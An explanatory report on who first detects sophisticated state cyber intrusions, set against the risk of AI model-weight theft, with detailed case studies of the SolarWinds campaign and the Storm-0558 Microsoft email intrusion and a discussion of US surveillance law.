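# Who detects sophisticated state intrusions first: governments, vendors or victims

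## What counts as detecting an intrusion first, and what can each party see?

A state intrusion is unauthorised access to a computer network by a government, or by hackers working on its behalf. Governments do this to read correspondence, to copy designs and records, and sometimes to gain access they can use later for sabotage. The intruders usually want to stay hidden, and they can do so for months. The first to notice may be the victim, meaning the organisation whose network or data the intruders broke into. It may also be a vendor, a company that supplies others with security services, software or cloud computing, or it may be a government. A government may notice an intrusion as a victim with networks of its own, or as an intelligence service that watches foreign hackers.

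AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have given this old question a new object. Frontier models, in the definition of RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from an American research organisation, are models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on other computers, out of the developer's control. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with research know-how, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights form a discrete digital object that a company can keep on secured servers, so the developer has something definite to guard and the thief has something definite to take. (Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs,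 is a separate problem. It requires no copy of the weights.)

A skilled intruder can copy an AI model's weights and leave without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out, as the trade publication SecurityWeek points out. The model continues to answer customers exactly as before. To detect the theft, someone has to find traces of the copying in the systems of the developer or its suppliers, or learn of it from the thief's side.

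### Four moments that can each count as "first"

"Detection" covers several events that may be months apart. First, someone notices an anomaly, such as a login at an odd hour. Recognition is understanding that the anomaly is an intrusion and what kind it is. Attribution is establishing who did it. Public disclosure may come much later or not at all.

Three parties can each claim to have detected the same intrusion first, as an invented example shows. Hackers working for a foreign state break into a company that designs ship engines. On 10 February, an allied intelligence service that has been reading the hackers' mail learns that they are boasting of engine drawings from a supplier they do not name. On 3 March, an administrator at the company sees an account copying files at night, asks the account's owner about it, gets a plausible answer and drops the matter. On 20 April, a security firm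 working for another client finds malicious software that reports to a rented server. It discovers that the engine company's machines contact the same server, and calls the company. The company saw the first sign in its own network, but the security firm was the first to recognise an intrusion there. The intelligence service knew of a theft, and who was responsible, before either of them, but did not know which company to warn.

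So the moments need not come in order, and a detection date means little unless the reader knows which moment it marks. Dwell time, the number of days between the first break-in and its detection, also depends on which moment counts as detection. In the example, it is about seven weeks longer if detection is dated to the telephone call rather than to the administrator's first suspicion. The call is an external notification, the usual term for when a victim learns of an intrusion from someone outside.

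Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, distinguishes technical attribution from political attribution. Technical attribution links an intrusion to a known group by its methods, servers and malicious software. Private analysts can do this with varying confidence, although some intruders plant clues that point to someone else. Political attribution publicly or legally holds a state responsible. Talos considers this a job for governments because it requires intelligence that a company's security team does not have.

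The Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence* describes how security firms and governments differ in their motives for disclosing intrusions. A firm that announces a discovery wins customers. A government may prefer silence because an announcement could expose its sources, make it look weak or bring pressure to retaliate. The public record is therefore more reliable on who announced an intrusion first than on who knew about it first. It probably understates what intelligence services knew, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

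### What each party can see

The table sets out the usual position of each party. Any of them can learn more if another party chooses to share.

| Party | What it can observe | What it normally cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Its own machines, accounts and network traffic | Other victims; its cloud provider's internal systems; the thief |
| Security company | Telemetry from the customers it protects | Networks of organisations that are not customers |
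| Software maker or cloud provider | Its own infrastructure and customers' use of it | Machines that its customers run elsewhere |
| Government as network owner | Its own agencies' networks | The same things as any other victim |
| Government as intelligence service | Foreign hackers' messages, servers and people, where it has access | Private networks at home, without a legal order or the owner's help |

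Victims are closest to the evidence because their computers, networks and accounts produce telemetry, or records of activity. Logs on laptops and servers can record which programs started and with what commands. Account logs record who signed in, from where, and to which system. Network logs record which machines exchanged data, even if nobody can read the content, and other logs record the domain names each machine looked up. Talos recommends collecting all of these because an intruder who hides well on one machine may still produce an odd pattern of connections.

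Skilled intruders are hard to detect because they look like staff. According to Talos, state hackers commonly sign in with valid credentials and then use the administration tools already on the network. Their queries to the staff directory look routine because a real administrator would type the same commands. Exfiltration, or moving stolen data out of the network, can blend into normal traffic. Some intruders erase the logs on machines they have used, so Talos advises immediately sending copies to a central store that nobody can overwrite. Defenders are left to compare behaviour with a baseline of normal activity, which becomes outdated whenever an administrator changes teams or the company installs a new application. Talos is part of Cisco, which sells monitoring products and has a commercial interest in telling customers that default settings fall short. Still, the explanation is plausible,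 and it shows how a victim can have the first sign of an intrusion in its logs for months without recognising it.

A security company can compare activity across its clients, so a strange connection that would mean little at one client becomes a lead when it appears at six. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the large firms can see hundreds of thousands of client machines. By contrast, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps organisations such as power companies and hospitals defend themselves, cannot directly see those organisations' systems and logs, and they do not have to cooperate with it. Security firms often share findings with each other before they fully understand an attack. The article also raises the possibility that a firm and a government could study different parts of the same attack without knowing of each other's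 work.

Software makers and cloud providers can also see evidence that others cannot. A customer who rents computing or email from a cloud provider can read the logs that the provider supplies, but cannot inspect the underlying systems, such as those that issue the provider's own digital keys. If an intruder is in those systems, only the provider has the direct evidence, and it may still miss it. In the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023, the US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed before Microsoft did. If an AI developer keeps its model weights on rented machines, the cloud provider might also hold traces of a theft.

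Cloud providers can also host the attackers' servers. In a campaign that came to light in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. They controlled infected machines from servers leased from Amazon Web Services in the United States, according to *Mind the Gap*, an article in the computer security newsletter Zero Day. Traffic between two American machines attracts less suspicion than traffic that goes straight to Russia or China.

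On its own networks, a government can see roughly what any other large organisation can, and it has full legal authority to read its own logs. That authority did not help much with SolarWinds. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator and longtime critic of surveillance law, told Zero Day that the government did not catch the hackers in any of the nine federal agencies they got into. Even the systems that the FBI uses for lawful interception are a target. CPO Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Accused of Security Breach Involving FBI Surveillance Systems* relays reports that someone first noticed a breach there on 17 February 2026.

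An intelligence service starts with the attacker, so it may know who is responsible for an intrusion before it knows who the victim is. NSA's *Authorities* describes how the US National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications. The agency picks a foreign person or organisation of interest, maps that target's contacts, works out how they communicate and over what equipment, and looks for weaknesses through which it can listen. Other services use human agents for the same purpose, or break into the hackers' own servers. These methods work only against attackers whom the service has already chosen to watch, or who talk to someone it watches.

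There is some official evidence that the method can reveal thefts. NSA's *FISA Section 702 Foreign Intelligence Mission Outcomes* lists, among the results of one interception programme, the discovery that a foreign adversary had used a cyberattack to obtain sensitive information about the US military. Another entry concerns an adversary that had broken into critical US government systems and gained extensive access to non-public records. In that case the government was both the victim and the party that learned of the intrusion through interception. The list was plainly meant to show the programme's worth, and neither entry gives a date, names the adversary or establishes that the victims were still unaware when the intercepts came in.

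A government may also see many targets at once. The FBI notified at least 600 organisations that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group, had shown interest in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). Those warnings became public about a year after the campaign was discovered, so they are evidence that the FBI saw many targets, but not that it detected the intrusions first.

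### What American law allows a government to see at home

Several of the leading AI developers are American companies, so what US agencies may monitor inside the United States affects who could notice a theft. According to the NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, the agency's mission covers foreign powers, organisations and persons and international terrorists. Its basic authority, Executive Order 12333, applies mainly to the communications of foreigners outside the country. Zero Day reports that the agency may not monitor domestic networks unless they belong to the military. The NSA works with private companies through its cybersecurity collaboration centre, but that centre exists to protect national security systems, the defence department and its contractors.

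A second authority, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), lets the government compel US communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. According to the intelligence agencies' 2026 booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, they may not target anyone in the United States or any "U.S. person" anywhere, which includes a corporation formed in the United States. The agencies therefore may not target an American AI developer, but they may search for its name. The FBI looks for the names of American companies in messages it has already collected, to find out whether foreign hackers are after them and to warn them. In principle, then, US agencies could read what a foreign thief writes about an AI developer, but they would see nothing of the developer's own servers.

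Foreign hackers know that the NSA can see less inside the United States than abroad. In March 2021 Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, told senators that it might see what happens abroad but that adversaries moved quickly once inside the country, using American internet providers, KPBS (2021) reported. CyberScoop's *US lacks visibility into digital espionage at home, NSA boss says* quotes him as saying they could finish and take everything down "before a warrant can be issued". He said the nation needed to see what was going on, but not necessarily the NSA, according to Breaking Defense's *Nakasone Warns Adversaries Hack Unseen in US* (2021).

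The FBI does most of this work inside the United States. In an ordinary criminal case, its agents can get a search warrant by showing probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime. In a foreign intelligence case, they go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) explains that this court can approve electronic surveillance, physical searches, devices that record who contacts whom, and access to certain business records. For surveillance and searches, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using the place or equipment to be monitored or searched.

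Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, gave Zero Day an example of how legal limits on searching American computers can hinder detection. The NSA sees a large amount of data go from an American computer to one in Europe, and a large amount go from the European computer to St Petersburg. The data may be stolen, and examining the American computer would probably show whether it is. But to look inside, the government needs grounds to believe that a foreign power is using the computer, which is often what it hopes to find out by looking. A theft of model weights through a rented server could look much like this from abroad.

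Critics of the "blind spot" argument reply that FISA already allows surveillance without a warrant for up to seven days in an emergency. Gerstell answers that the emergency rule requires the same probable cause, and that he knew of no case where it had been used for this kind of investigation. He proposed brief monitoring of a single suspect address, limited to perhaps 72 hours, with strict rules on deleting the data. A specialist on the court told Zero Day that this would bypass the safeguard. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, suggested making cloud providers check the identity of foreign customers, so that hackers would have to use servers abroad, which the NSA can break into freely. Hackers could still hijack the server of a customer who had passed the check.

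Wyden's point about the nine agencies counts against the idea that wider monitoring would have caught SolarWinds. It does not settle the matter, because monitoring a server that controls many infected machines may reveal the attackers even when no single victim's logs do. But a warrant requires suspicion. Investigators can use one to turn a first sign into recognition, but someone else has usually had to supply that sign. Consent is often the quickest route, because a victim or vendor that suspects something can hand its own records to the FBI. The White House took this approach in 2021, planning to improve information sharing by companies and seeking no new surveillance powers for the time being.

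Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing orders continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Collection can go on until 17 March 2027, and in November Congress was still divided over renewal, with Wyden and others holding out for a warrant requirement, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order, with probable cause, for each foreign target whose messages it wants from an American provider. The government should be able to meet that test easily for a known military hacking unit, but might not for a newly discovered email account with an unknown owner, which is how an unfamiliar intruder may first appear.

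## How did SolarWinds come to light, and who had seen signs of it earlier?

The hackers in the SolarWinds campaign were unfamiliar in this way. In late 2020 investigators asked Microsoft and the US intelligence agencies about the addresses of the hackers' servers, and nobody had seen them in use before. By then the campaign had been running for well over a year, and people at several organisations had noticed something odd about the software used to spread it.

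### How the operation worked

SolarWinds sells a program called Orion, which lets an IT department watch its whole network from one screen. Orion needs access to nearly every machine to do this, so anyone who controls an organisation's Orion server is well placed to reach the rest of its network. The hackers avoided having to break into each organisation separately by breaking into SolarWinds, which sent updates to all of them.

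The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, sued SolarWinds in 2023 for misleading investors about its security. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the hackers got into the company's network in January 2019 with stolen credentials, came and went for almost two years, and copied about seven million emails from more than 70 employees, including some in the security group. The court dismissed most of the case, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). In November 2025 the SEC and SolarWinds jointly asked the court to end the rest, according to OffSeq's *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case After Years of High-Stakes Cybersecurity Scrutiny*. But the complaint quotes internal messages and sworn testimony, and it has the most detail on what SolarWinds knew and when.

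In autumn 2019 the hackers slipped a harmless piece of code into Orion to test whether it would reach customers. It only checked what kind of processor the computer had. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, which SolarWinds hired to investigate, dated the test to 12 September in NPR's April 2021 investigation, *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, though others put it in October or November. Nobody noticed the test, and in February 2020 the hackers came back with a backdoor, which is code that gives an intruder a hidden way in.

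The hackers inserted their code during SolarWinds' automated build process, which turns the source code that programmers write into the executable files that customers install. They planted a tool on the build system that swapped in their own file just before the conversion, so anyone at SolarWinds who reviewed the source code would find nothing wrong with it. Because the company digitally signs the files after this step, the finished update also carried the valid signature that customers use to tell whether anyone has altered the files. Customers who followed the standard advice to install updates promptly gave the hackers a way into their networks.

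About 18,000 customers downloaded the tampered updates between March and June 2020. The backdoor, which the security company FireEye later named SUNBURST, stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation so that nobody would connect its first message with the update. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described other precautions at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021). SUNBURST checked for nearly 50 products, including FireEye's and CrowdStrike's security software, and shut off any it found. It then sent the hackers a short profile of the network in traffic that imitated Orion's own.

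Nothing more happened to most recipients, but the hackers went further at nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, according to CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*. The agencies included the Treasury, the Justice Department and CISA, whose job is to protect the others. At these victims the hackers stole the digital keys and tokens that prove who a user is, then signed in as employees to read email and documents. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike told senators that the hackers used different server addresses for each victim, so an address found at one victim was little help in searching the next.

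The attackers also got in by routes other than Orion. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, cited a press report that as many as 30 percent of the victims had no connection to SolarWinds. Mandia said the most common other route was trying passwords, often ones leaked from other companies.

### What FireEye found, and whom it told

FireEye investigated more than 1,000 break-ins for clients in 2020. It was also one of the roughly 100 organisations the hackers had chosen to exploit. Mandia testified that they had been in its network for several months, active for a few hours at a time and then absent for as long as a week, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*.

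Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, dates the first sign to late November 2020. FireEye's employees signed in with a password and a code sent to their phone. An alert showed that one employee's account had registered a second phone to receive the codes. Employees often register new phones when popular models come out, and the alert would have been easy to dismiss. Someone on the security team called the employee, who said he had not registered a new phone. FireEye then knew it had an intruder, but not how the intruder had got in.

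The first briefing reminded Mandia of Russian intelligence operations he had investigated for the Air Force in the 1990s, and he called a board meeting the same day. More than 100 employees joined the investigation. They found that the intruders had taken FireEye's "red team" tools, which it uses to imitate hackers when testing a client's defences.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said at the hearing on 23 February 2021 that Microsoft first heard from FireEye roughly 90 days before, which would be around the end of November 2020. NPR reports that FireEye also called the FBI before it called SolarWinds. On 8 December FireEye announced that it had suffered what looked like a state-sponsored attack, and released more than 500 countermeasures against the stolen tools. No law required the announcement. FireEye did not mention Orion because it had not yet found the backdoor.

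The earliest trace of the intruders was on a server that ran Orion, so the investigators took the program apart. They found the backdoor in the update, which contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable. The update came to more than a million lines of assembly language when converted back into a form that specialists can read. Mandia told senators that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion", and that his staff looked there only after spending thousands of hours ruling out everything else.

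FireEye told SolarWinds on the morning of Saturday 12 December, in a call taken by Tim Brown, the head of security at SolarWinds. By then journalists had heard about it too. One called Mandia, who thought he had about a day before the story broke. On 13 December FireEye published technical signs that other organisations could use to search for the backdoor, and SolarWinds issued a statement it had drafted with the Department of Homeland Security. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products immediately.

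The next day, according to Krebs on Security (2020), Microsoft took control of a domain name the hackers used to communicate with infected machines. FireEye had also found a feature in SUNBURST that could stop it from running, and used that feature with help from Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy. This did not remove the hackers from networks where they had already gone beyond the initial infection.

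The public learned of the break-in at FireEye four days before SolarWinds learned that its own Orion software had let the hackers in. FireEye had not yet found the backdoor when it disclosed the break-in, so it could not warn SolarWinds. During those four days and the weeks before, the other victims had no reason to look at Orion.

Attribution took longer. FireEye compared the evidence with 17 years of its own cases and found no match. Mandia attributed the intrusion to Russia by elimination, because the behaviour did not fit Chinese, North Korean or Iranian espionage and was most consistent with what his company had seen from Russia. Kurtz said that CrowdStrike could not corroborate this but had seen nothing to contradict it. The hackers had removed anything from their code that might identify them. The Record reported that the US government first formally called Russia the "likely" culprit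 in January 2021. In April, the government named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Russia denies involvement.

### The earlier sightings

Volexity, a small security firm in Washington, had encountered these hackers long before FireEye did. In 2019 it found them in an American think tank's network, named them Dark Halo and removed them. They soon returned through a second backdoor, which they had planted three years earlier and never used, according to an extract in Longreads from an article by the journalist Kim Zetter. Orion was not involved at that stage.

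In early July 2020 Steven Adair, Volexity's founder, saw suspicious activity at a client where he had seen it before. He traced it back and thought it might be related to a bad SolarWinds update. He was right, but FireEye did not prove it until five months later. Volexity made sure the intruders were gone and did not investigate further. Adair told NPR he did not think he had enough evidence to approach SolarWinds or the government.

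The Justice Department had seen suspicious activity even earlier. In May 2020 one of its offices, the US Trustee Program, which oversees bankruptcy cases, installed Orion on a trial basis. Late that month the department noticed that the trial server was communicating with an unfamiliar system on the internet. This is the first publicly known instance of anyone noticing a sign of the Orion backdoor. The department asked Mandiant, a security firm then owned by FireEye, whether the server had been hacked. It also brought in Microsoft, though it is not clear why. The incident became widely known only years later, through a Wired investigation quoted in Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*.

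In June the department asked SolarWinds to investigate as well. SolarWinds traced the traffic to a component of Orion called BusinessLayer, which was trying to send out information about the network it was on. Brown thought that either the attacker had already been on the customer's system or someone was studying Orion for use in larger attacks. The backdoor's disguise seems to have misled him. Its messages looked like the ones Orion normally sends back to SolarWinds, and Brown later testified that he had thought they came from rogue software on the customer's machine that was targeting a SolarWinds server. The hackers were actually using SolarWinds' software to attack the customer.

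Some of Brown's colleagues were uneasy. One wrote on 18 June that Orion might have a vulnerability and that there might be other cases nobody had noticed. The SEC alleges that the company nevertheless scored the incident 0 on a scale from 0 to 3, that Brown did not tell the chief executive, and that the engineers never found the cause.

SolarWinds received a second report in October 2020, from Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that ran Orion on its own network. (The SEC did not name this company or the Trustee Program, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) identifies both.) Palo Alto had seen BusinessLayer contact a website and download a malicious file. According to the SEC, SolarWinds staff noticed that this resembled the Justice Department case and discussed it in messages. On a 5 November call, Palo Alto asked whether SolarWinds had ever seen Orion do this. An employee said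 no, and during the call typed to a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds blamed a patch that Palo Alto had not applied. Palo Alto replied in writing that this looked like an unknown vulnerability and urged SolarWinds to treat it as the work of an outside attacker.

Sudhakar Ramakrishna, who became chief executive of SolarWinds in January 2021, gave NPR a kinder account. He said the two security teams worked on the problem together for three months, couldn't identify a supply chain attack (one that reaches its victims through a supplier), and closed the ticket. That timeline doesn't fit if Palo Alto first contacted SolarWinds in October, because FireEye had identified the attack by 12 December, less than three months later. Palo Alto agreed to an interview with NPR but cancelled an hour beforehand.

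Nobody connected these early signs. Volexity kept its suspicion to itself. The Justice Department and Palo Alto each reported what they had seen, but neither is known to have heard of the other's case. SolarWinds knew of both and could have told Palo Alto about the Justice Department's case on 5 November. If the two security teams had known of each other's nearly identical cases, they would have had much less reason to blame a missing patch.

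SolarWinds also had not seen the backdoor's code until FireEye shared it on 12 December. Brown then linked it to both earlier cases within a day, and he testified that this took no further analysis. SolarWinds could in principle have found the backdoor in June by comparing the files it shipped with its own source code. That should have been easier for SolarWinds than for FireEye, which had only the finished program. But the hackers had counted on the fact that engineers who trust their build process have little reason to suspect a difference.

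Mandiant may also have seen two signs of the intrusion, one on the Justice Department's server in May and the other on its parent company's own network in November. Mandia's prepared statement does not mention the Justice Department work, and it is unclear whether that work helped with the later discovery. There are ordinary reasons why such cases stay unconnected. Mandia told the House that companies withhold information because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. Smith complained at the Senate hearing that information about attacks sits in silos, in the government as well as in companies.

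The Justice Department remained exposed. In January 2021 it said it had learned on 24 December of "previously unknown malicious activity" affecting about 3 percent of its Microsoft email accounts, Fortune (2021) reported. The discovery came almost seven months after the department first noticed the odd traffic from its trial server, and eleven days after FireEye's public warning.

### Why EINSTEIN did not catch the traffic

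The Department of Homeland Security uses a system called EINSTEIN to monitor traffic between civilian federal agencies and the internet. Christopher Krebs, the former head of CISA, told NPR that it catches only known threats. It compares traffic with signatures, such as addresses and patterns of code that analysts have already tied to an attacker. Nobody had yet tied the addresses or code used in the SolarWinds attack to an attacker. The hackers rented servers in the United States, changed addresses from victim to victim and made their messages look like Orion's. EINSTEIN also does not scan software updates, so it might have missed the backdoor on its way in even if analysts had a signature for the code.

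Krebs defended the approach by saying that 90 to 95 percent of threats, including Russian ones, use known techniques. That is a fair argument for having such a system, but EINSTEIN still depends on someone else to recognise a new technique before it can search for it at every agency. If the Justice Department's advisers had understood the traffic from the trial server in June 2020, other agencies could have started looking for it six months sooner.

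At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden suggested a much simpler defense, cutting Orion off from the internet. Ramakrishna confirmed that Orion does not need the internet for its regular work. The Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the backdoor could not communicate with the hackers and did no harm. Other agencies could have done the same, or used a firewall to block the server's outgoing connections. The firewall's log of blocked connections might also have provided a first sign of the intrusion, much like the one the Justice Department noticed. Wyden's remedy would not have stopped hackers who signed in with leaked passwords, but it was inexpensive and needed no new surveillance powers.

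EINSTEIN protects the government's own networks, but US intelligence also seems to have missed the campaign. NPR reports that the campaign surprised the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, although both look for signs of coming attacks inside foreign networks. Krebs's explanation was that the SVR knows the NSA is watching, got into American networks from wherever it was operating, and has hackers who are very hard to track.

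The best public evidence that the intelligence agencies did not already know of the campaign is Mandia's testimony that they did not recognise the addresses used against FireEye. This evidence is limited, because the hackers used different addresses for other victims, and an agency with a secret source might not have told a private company what it knew. Still, it is hard to believe that an agency that knew of the campaign would have let Russian intelligence read federal officials' email for months.

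### Did a private company find what the government missed?

Warner gave a version of the usual summary of SolarWinds when he opened the hearing, saying that neither the government's "multibillion-dollar" cybersecurity effort nor anyone else had detected the hack until FireEye did.

If "detected" means that someone understood what was happening, the public record supports him. But a government department noticed the first sign about six months earlier, on one of its own servers. It responded roughly as a sensible victim should, by asking a leading security firm, Microsoft and the maker of the software about it. None of them worked out what it meant. Although EINSTEIN and the NSA missed the campaign altogether, private companies were largely responsible for the failure to follow up the best early clue.

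FireEye was itself a victim, so calling it "a private company" is also misleading. It spotted the hackers through an odd entry in its own account records, which many other organisations could have noticed in theirs, and not through telemetry from its customers, where SUNBURST was built to shut off FireEye's software. Few victims could have followed up as FireEye did, because few can put 100 experienced investigators on one case or have as much to lose by not knowing how the thieves got in. Being a security company was not enough by itself, since Volexity, Palo Alto and Mandiant had all seen part of the same campaign without uncovering the rest.

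Almost every other victim learned of the intrusion from an outside party. Mandia told the House that these organisations "had no idea" until law enforcement or a business partner, such as FireEye or Microsoft, notified them. Microsoft identified about 60 of them among its customers, but Smith said the company could see the hackers only once they moved from a customer's own servers into Microsoft's cloud.

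Warner wondered whether the operation would still have been unknown in February 2021 if FireEye had not found the hackers and come forward. Senator Marco Rubio thought it might have continued. Someone else might have discovered it, since Palo Alto already suspected an unknown flaw in Orion and SolarWinds had two matching reports. But SolarWinds had closed the ticket, according to Ramakrishna.

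## Why did the State Department detect Storm-0558 before Microsoft did?

In June 2023 the State Department noticed something odd on its own systems and asked Microsoft about it. The Justice Department's earlier questions about Orion had led nowhere, but the State Department had confirmed an intrusion within three days. The hackers belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators tie to the Chinese government.

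The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of officials and private security experts that investigated major incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 20 organisations for the review, including Microsoft, the State Department and the NSA, but much of what it learned about Microsoft's systems came from Microsoft.

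### How one stolen key opened so many mailboxes

When someone signs in to an email account in Microsoft's cloud, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a piece of data that serves as proof of identity. It signs each token with a secret cryptographic key, and the mail service opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. A thief who has the key can make tokens for any user without a password and without contacting the identity system.

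Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire in March 2021. Staff replaced these keys by hand, but Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major cloud outage linked to that work in 2021. It had no system to alert staff to aging keys, so this one still worked in 2023.

A consumer key should not have opened the mailboxes of companies and government departments, but a second mistake allowed it to, as Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) describes. In 2018 the company began publishing the details of its consumer and enterprise keys in one place. It gave programmers a software library that checked whether a signature was genuine, but not whether the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers adopted this arrangement in 2022 and wrongly assumed the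 library checked both. The key could then open essentially any account in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

The hackers were selective, and Microsoft told the Board that they seemed to have weighed what they wanted to read against the risk of detection. They read email at 22 organisations and in 503 personal accounts, most of them American. Their victims included Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary; Nicholas Burns, the ambassador to China; and Don Bacon, a Republican congressman. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The intrusion began by 15 May 2023 and may have begun earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

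### What the department's alert picked up

The State Department's security staff first saw anomalies in access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, an alert rule they had written themselves, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times.

The rule used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when a user or program opens items in a mailbox. The department had listed the programs that normally read its mailboxes and how they behaved, and the rule flagged any departure from that pattern. Each program that reads email has an identification number, and the number that exposed the hackers belonged to an application that did not normally open mail there, according to *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory from CISA and the FBI.

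The rule could therefore catch a technique that nobody had seen before, which EINSTEIN's list of known threats could not do in the SolarWinds campaign. The hackers' tokens looked valid, but opening the emails still left a record. CISA later imitated the operation with its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving that record. CISA and the FBI knew of no other audit log that would have revealed the activity.

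State Department staff investigated the alerts even though the activity might have been normal, the rule had raised false alarms before, and they rated the event as only moderately serious. They contacted Microsoft the same day and worked through a holiday weekend. They noticed that the mailboxes belonged to people supporting the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which helped them interpret the activity. By 19 June they had confirmed that an intruder had been in six accounts, and they eventually found 13.

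On 21 June the State Department told the FBI that the intruder had been in its mailboxes between 13 and 20 June. If the intruder first got in on 13 June, the department noticed within about two days, which is very fast for a state intrusion. The hackers had access to other victims' mailboxes for at least six weeks. Although a customer could detect the effects of the forged tokens, only Microsoft could cancel the key, and the hackers were still reading the department's mail four days after it raised the alarm.

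Microsoft was first to work out what kind of intrusion it was and who was responsible. It recognised servers that Storm-0558 used, but assumed at first that the group had stolen passwords or infected someone's device. On 26 June its investigators realised that the tokens had not come from Microsoft's identity system, although they carried the signature of a Microsoft key. The next day the company gave the incident its highest urgency rating. (The Board dates the cancellation of the key to 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order.)

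### Why Microsoft had not seen it

Microsoft had evidence that the State Department lacked. It could in principle have known which tokens it had issued, and therefore which were forged. But its mail service accepted the forged tokens because it checked only their signatures, which were valid.

Other cloud providers had better ways to detect forged credentials. After hackers broke into Google in 2009, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, Google rebuilt its identity system to record every credential it issues in a database wherever possible, so a forged credential would have no matching entry. Some providers also put proprietary data into their tokens, which a forger might not know to copy. The Board found that Microsoft could probably have stopped or detected the intrusion itself if it had looked for tokens that its own software would not have produced. It called the intrusion preventable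 and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also noted that Google had linked Storm-0558 to the hackers behind Aurora, so Microsoft had had well over a decade to prepare for hackers who target sign-in systems.

At a House hearing in June 2024, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, criticised Microsoft for leaving the State Department to discover the intrusion. Microsoft's Brad Smith said this was how things should work, because "no one entity in the ecosystem can see everything" (Insurance Journal, 2024). Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits.

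Smith's point about the mailboxes was reasonable, because a program that is out of place at the State Department may be ordinary at a university, and the department knew its own habits better than Microsoft did. But his answer does not excuse Microsoft's failure to spot the forged tokens, because no customer could have compared them with Microsoft's records. In written testimony published by Microsoft (2024), Smith accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Thompson's complaint also had some merit because the government buys so much from Microsoft. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), he put Microsoft's share of the federal government's productivity software at an estimated 85 percent.

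The US government detected Storm-0558 first, but as a Microsoft customer monitoring its own email. The State Department used its own logs, its own detection rule and its staff's knowledge of their email. A bank with the same licence and equally good analysts could have done the same. Nothing in the Board's account suggests that secret intelligence prompted the discovery. The NSA joined the response later, and the FBI shared what it knew about the hackers after the department contacted it. The government also used its legal powers only after the discovery. On 21 June it obtained a copy of a server that the hackers had rented from an American company, which revealed another compromised account at the department. Storm-0558 is therefore good evidence that a government department can monitor its own mailboxes well, but little evidence that a government would notice a theft from another organisation's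 network.

### Where the warnings went, and where they went astray

The State Department could warn Microsoft, CISA and the FBI, but it could not tell whose email the hackers were reading elsewhere. Only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. This became easier once Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key, because any further use of the key had to come from the hackers.

Microsoft notified a British organisation on 19 June and the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after the State Department's call. It first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had had access since 6 June, 17 days before Microsoft notified Commerce. Commerce could not check the earlier period itself because it did not have the more expensive licence, and Microsoft had not kept the detailed logs for customers without one. Microsoft shared some other records,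 including ones from its internal monitoring, but not enough for Commerce to make a full assessment.

Uncertainty also slowed the response. Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it could confirm more details. CISA, which already had staff at the State Department on a routine search for intruders, contacted Microsoft instead. Microsoft did share an early theory with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but it turned out to be wrong. The theory was that the hackers were probably stealing tokens from people's devices, particularly iPhones, so the British team spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could.

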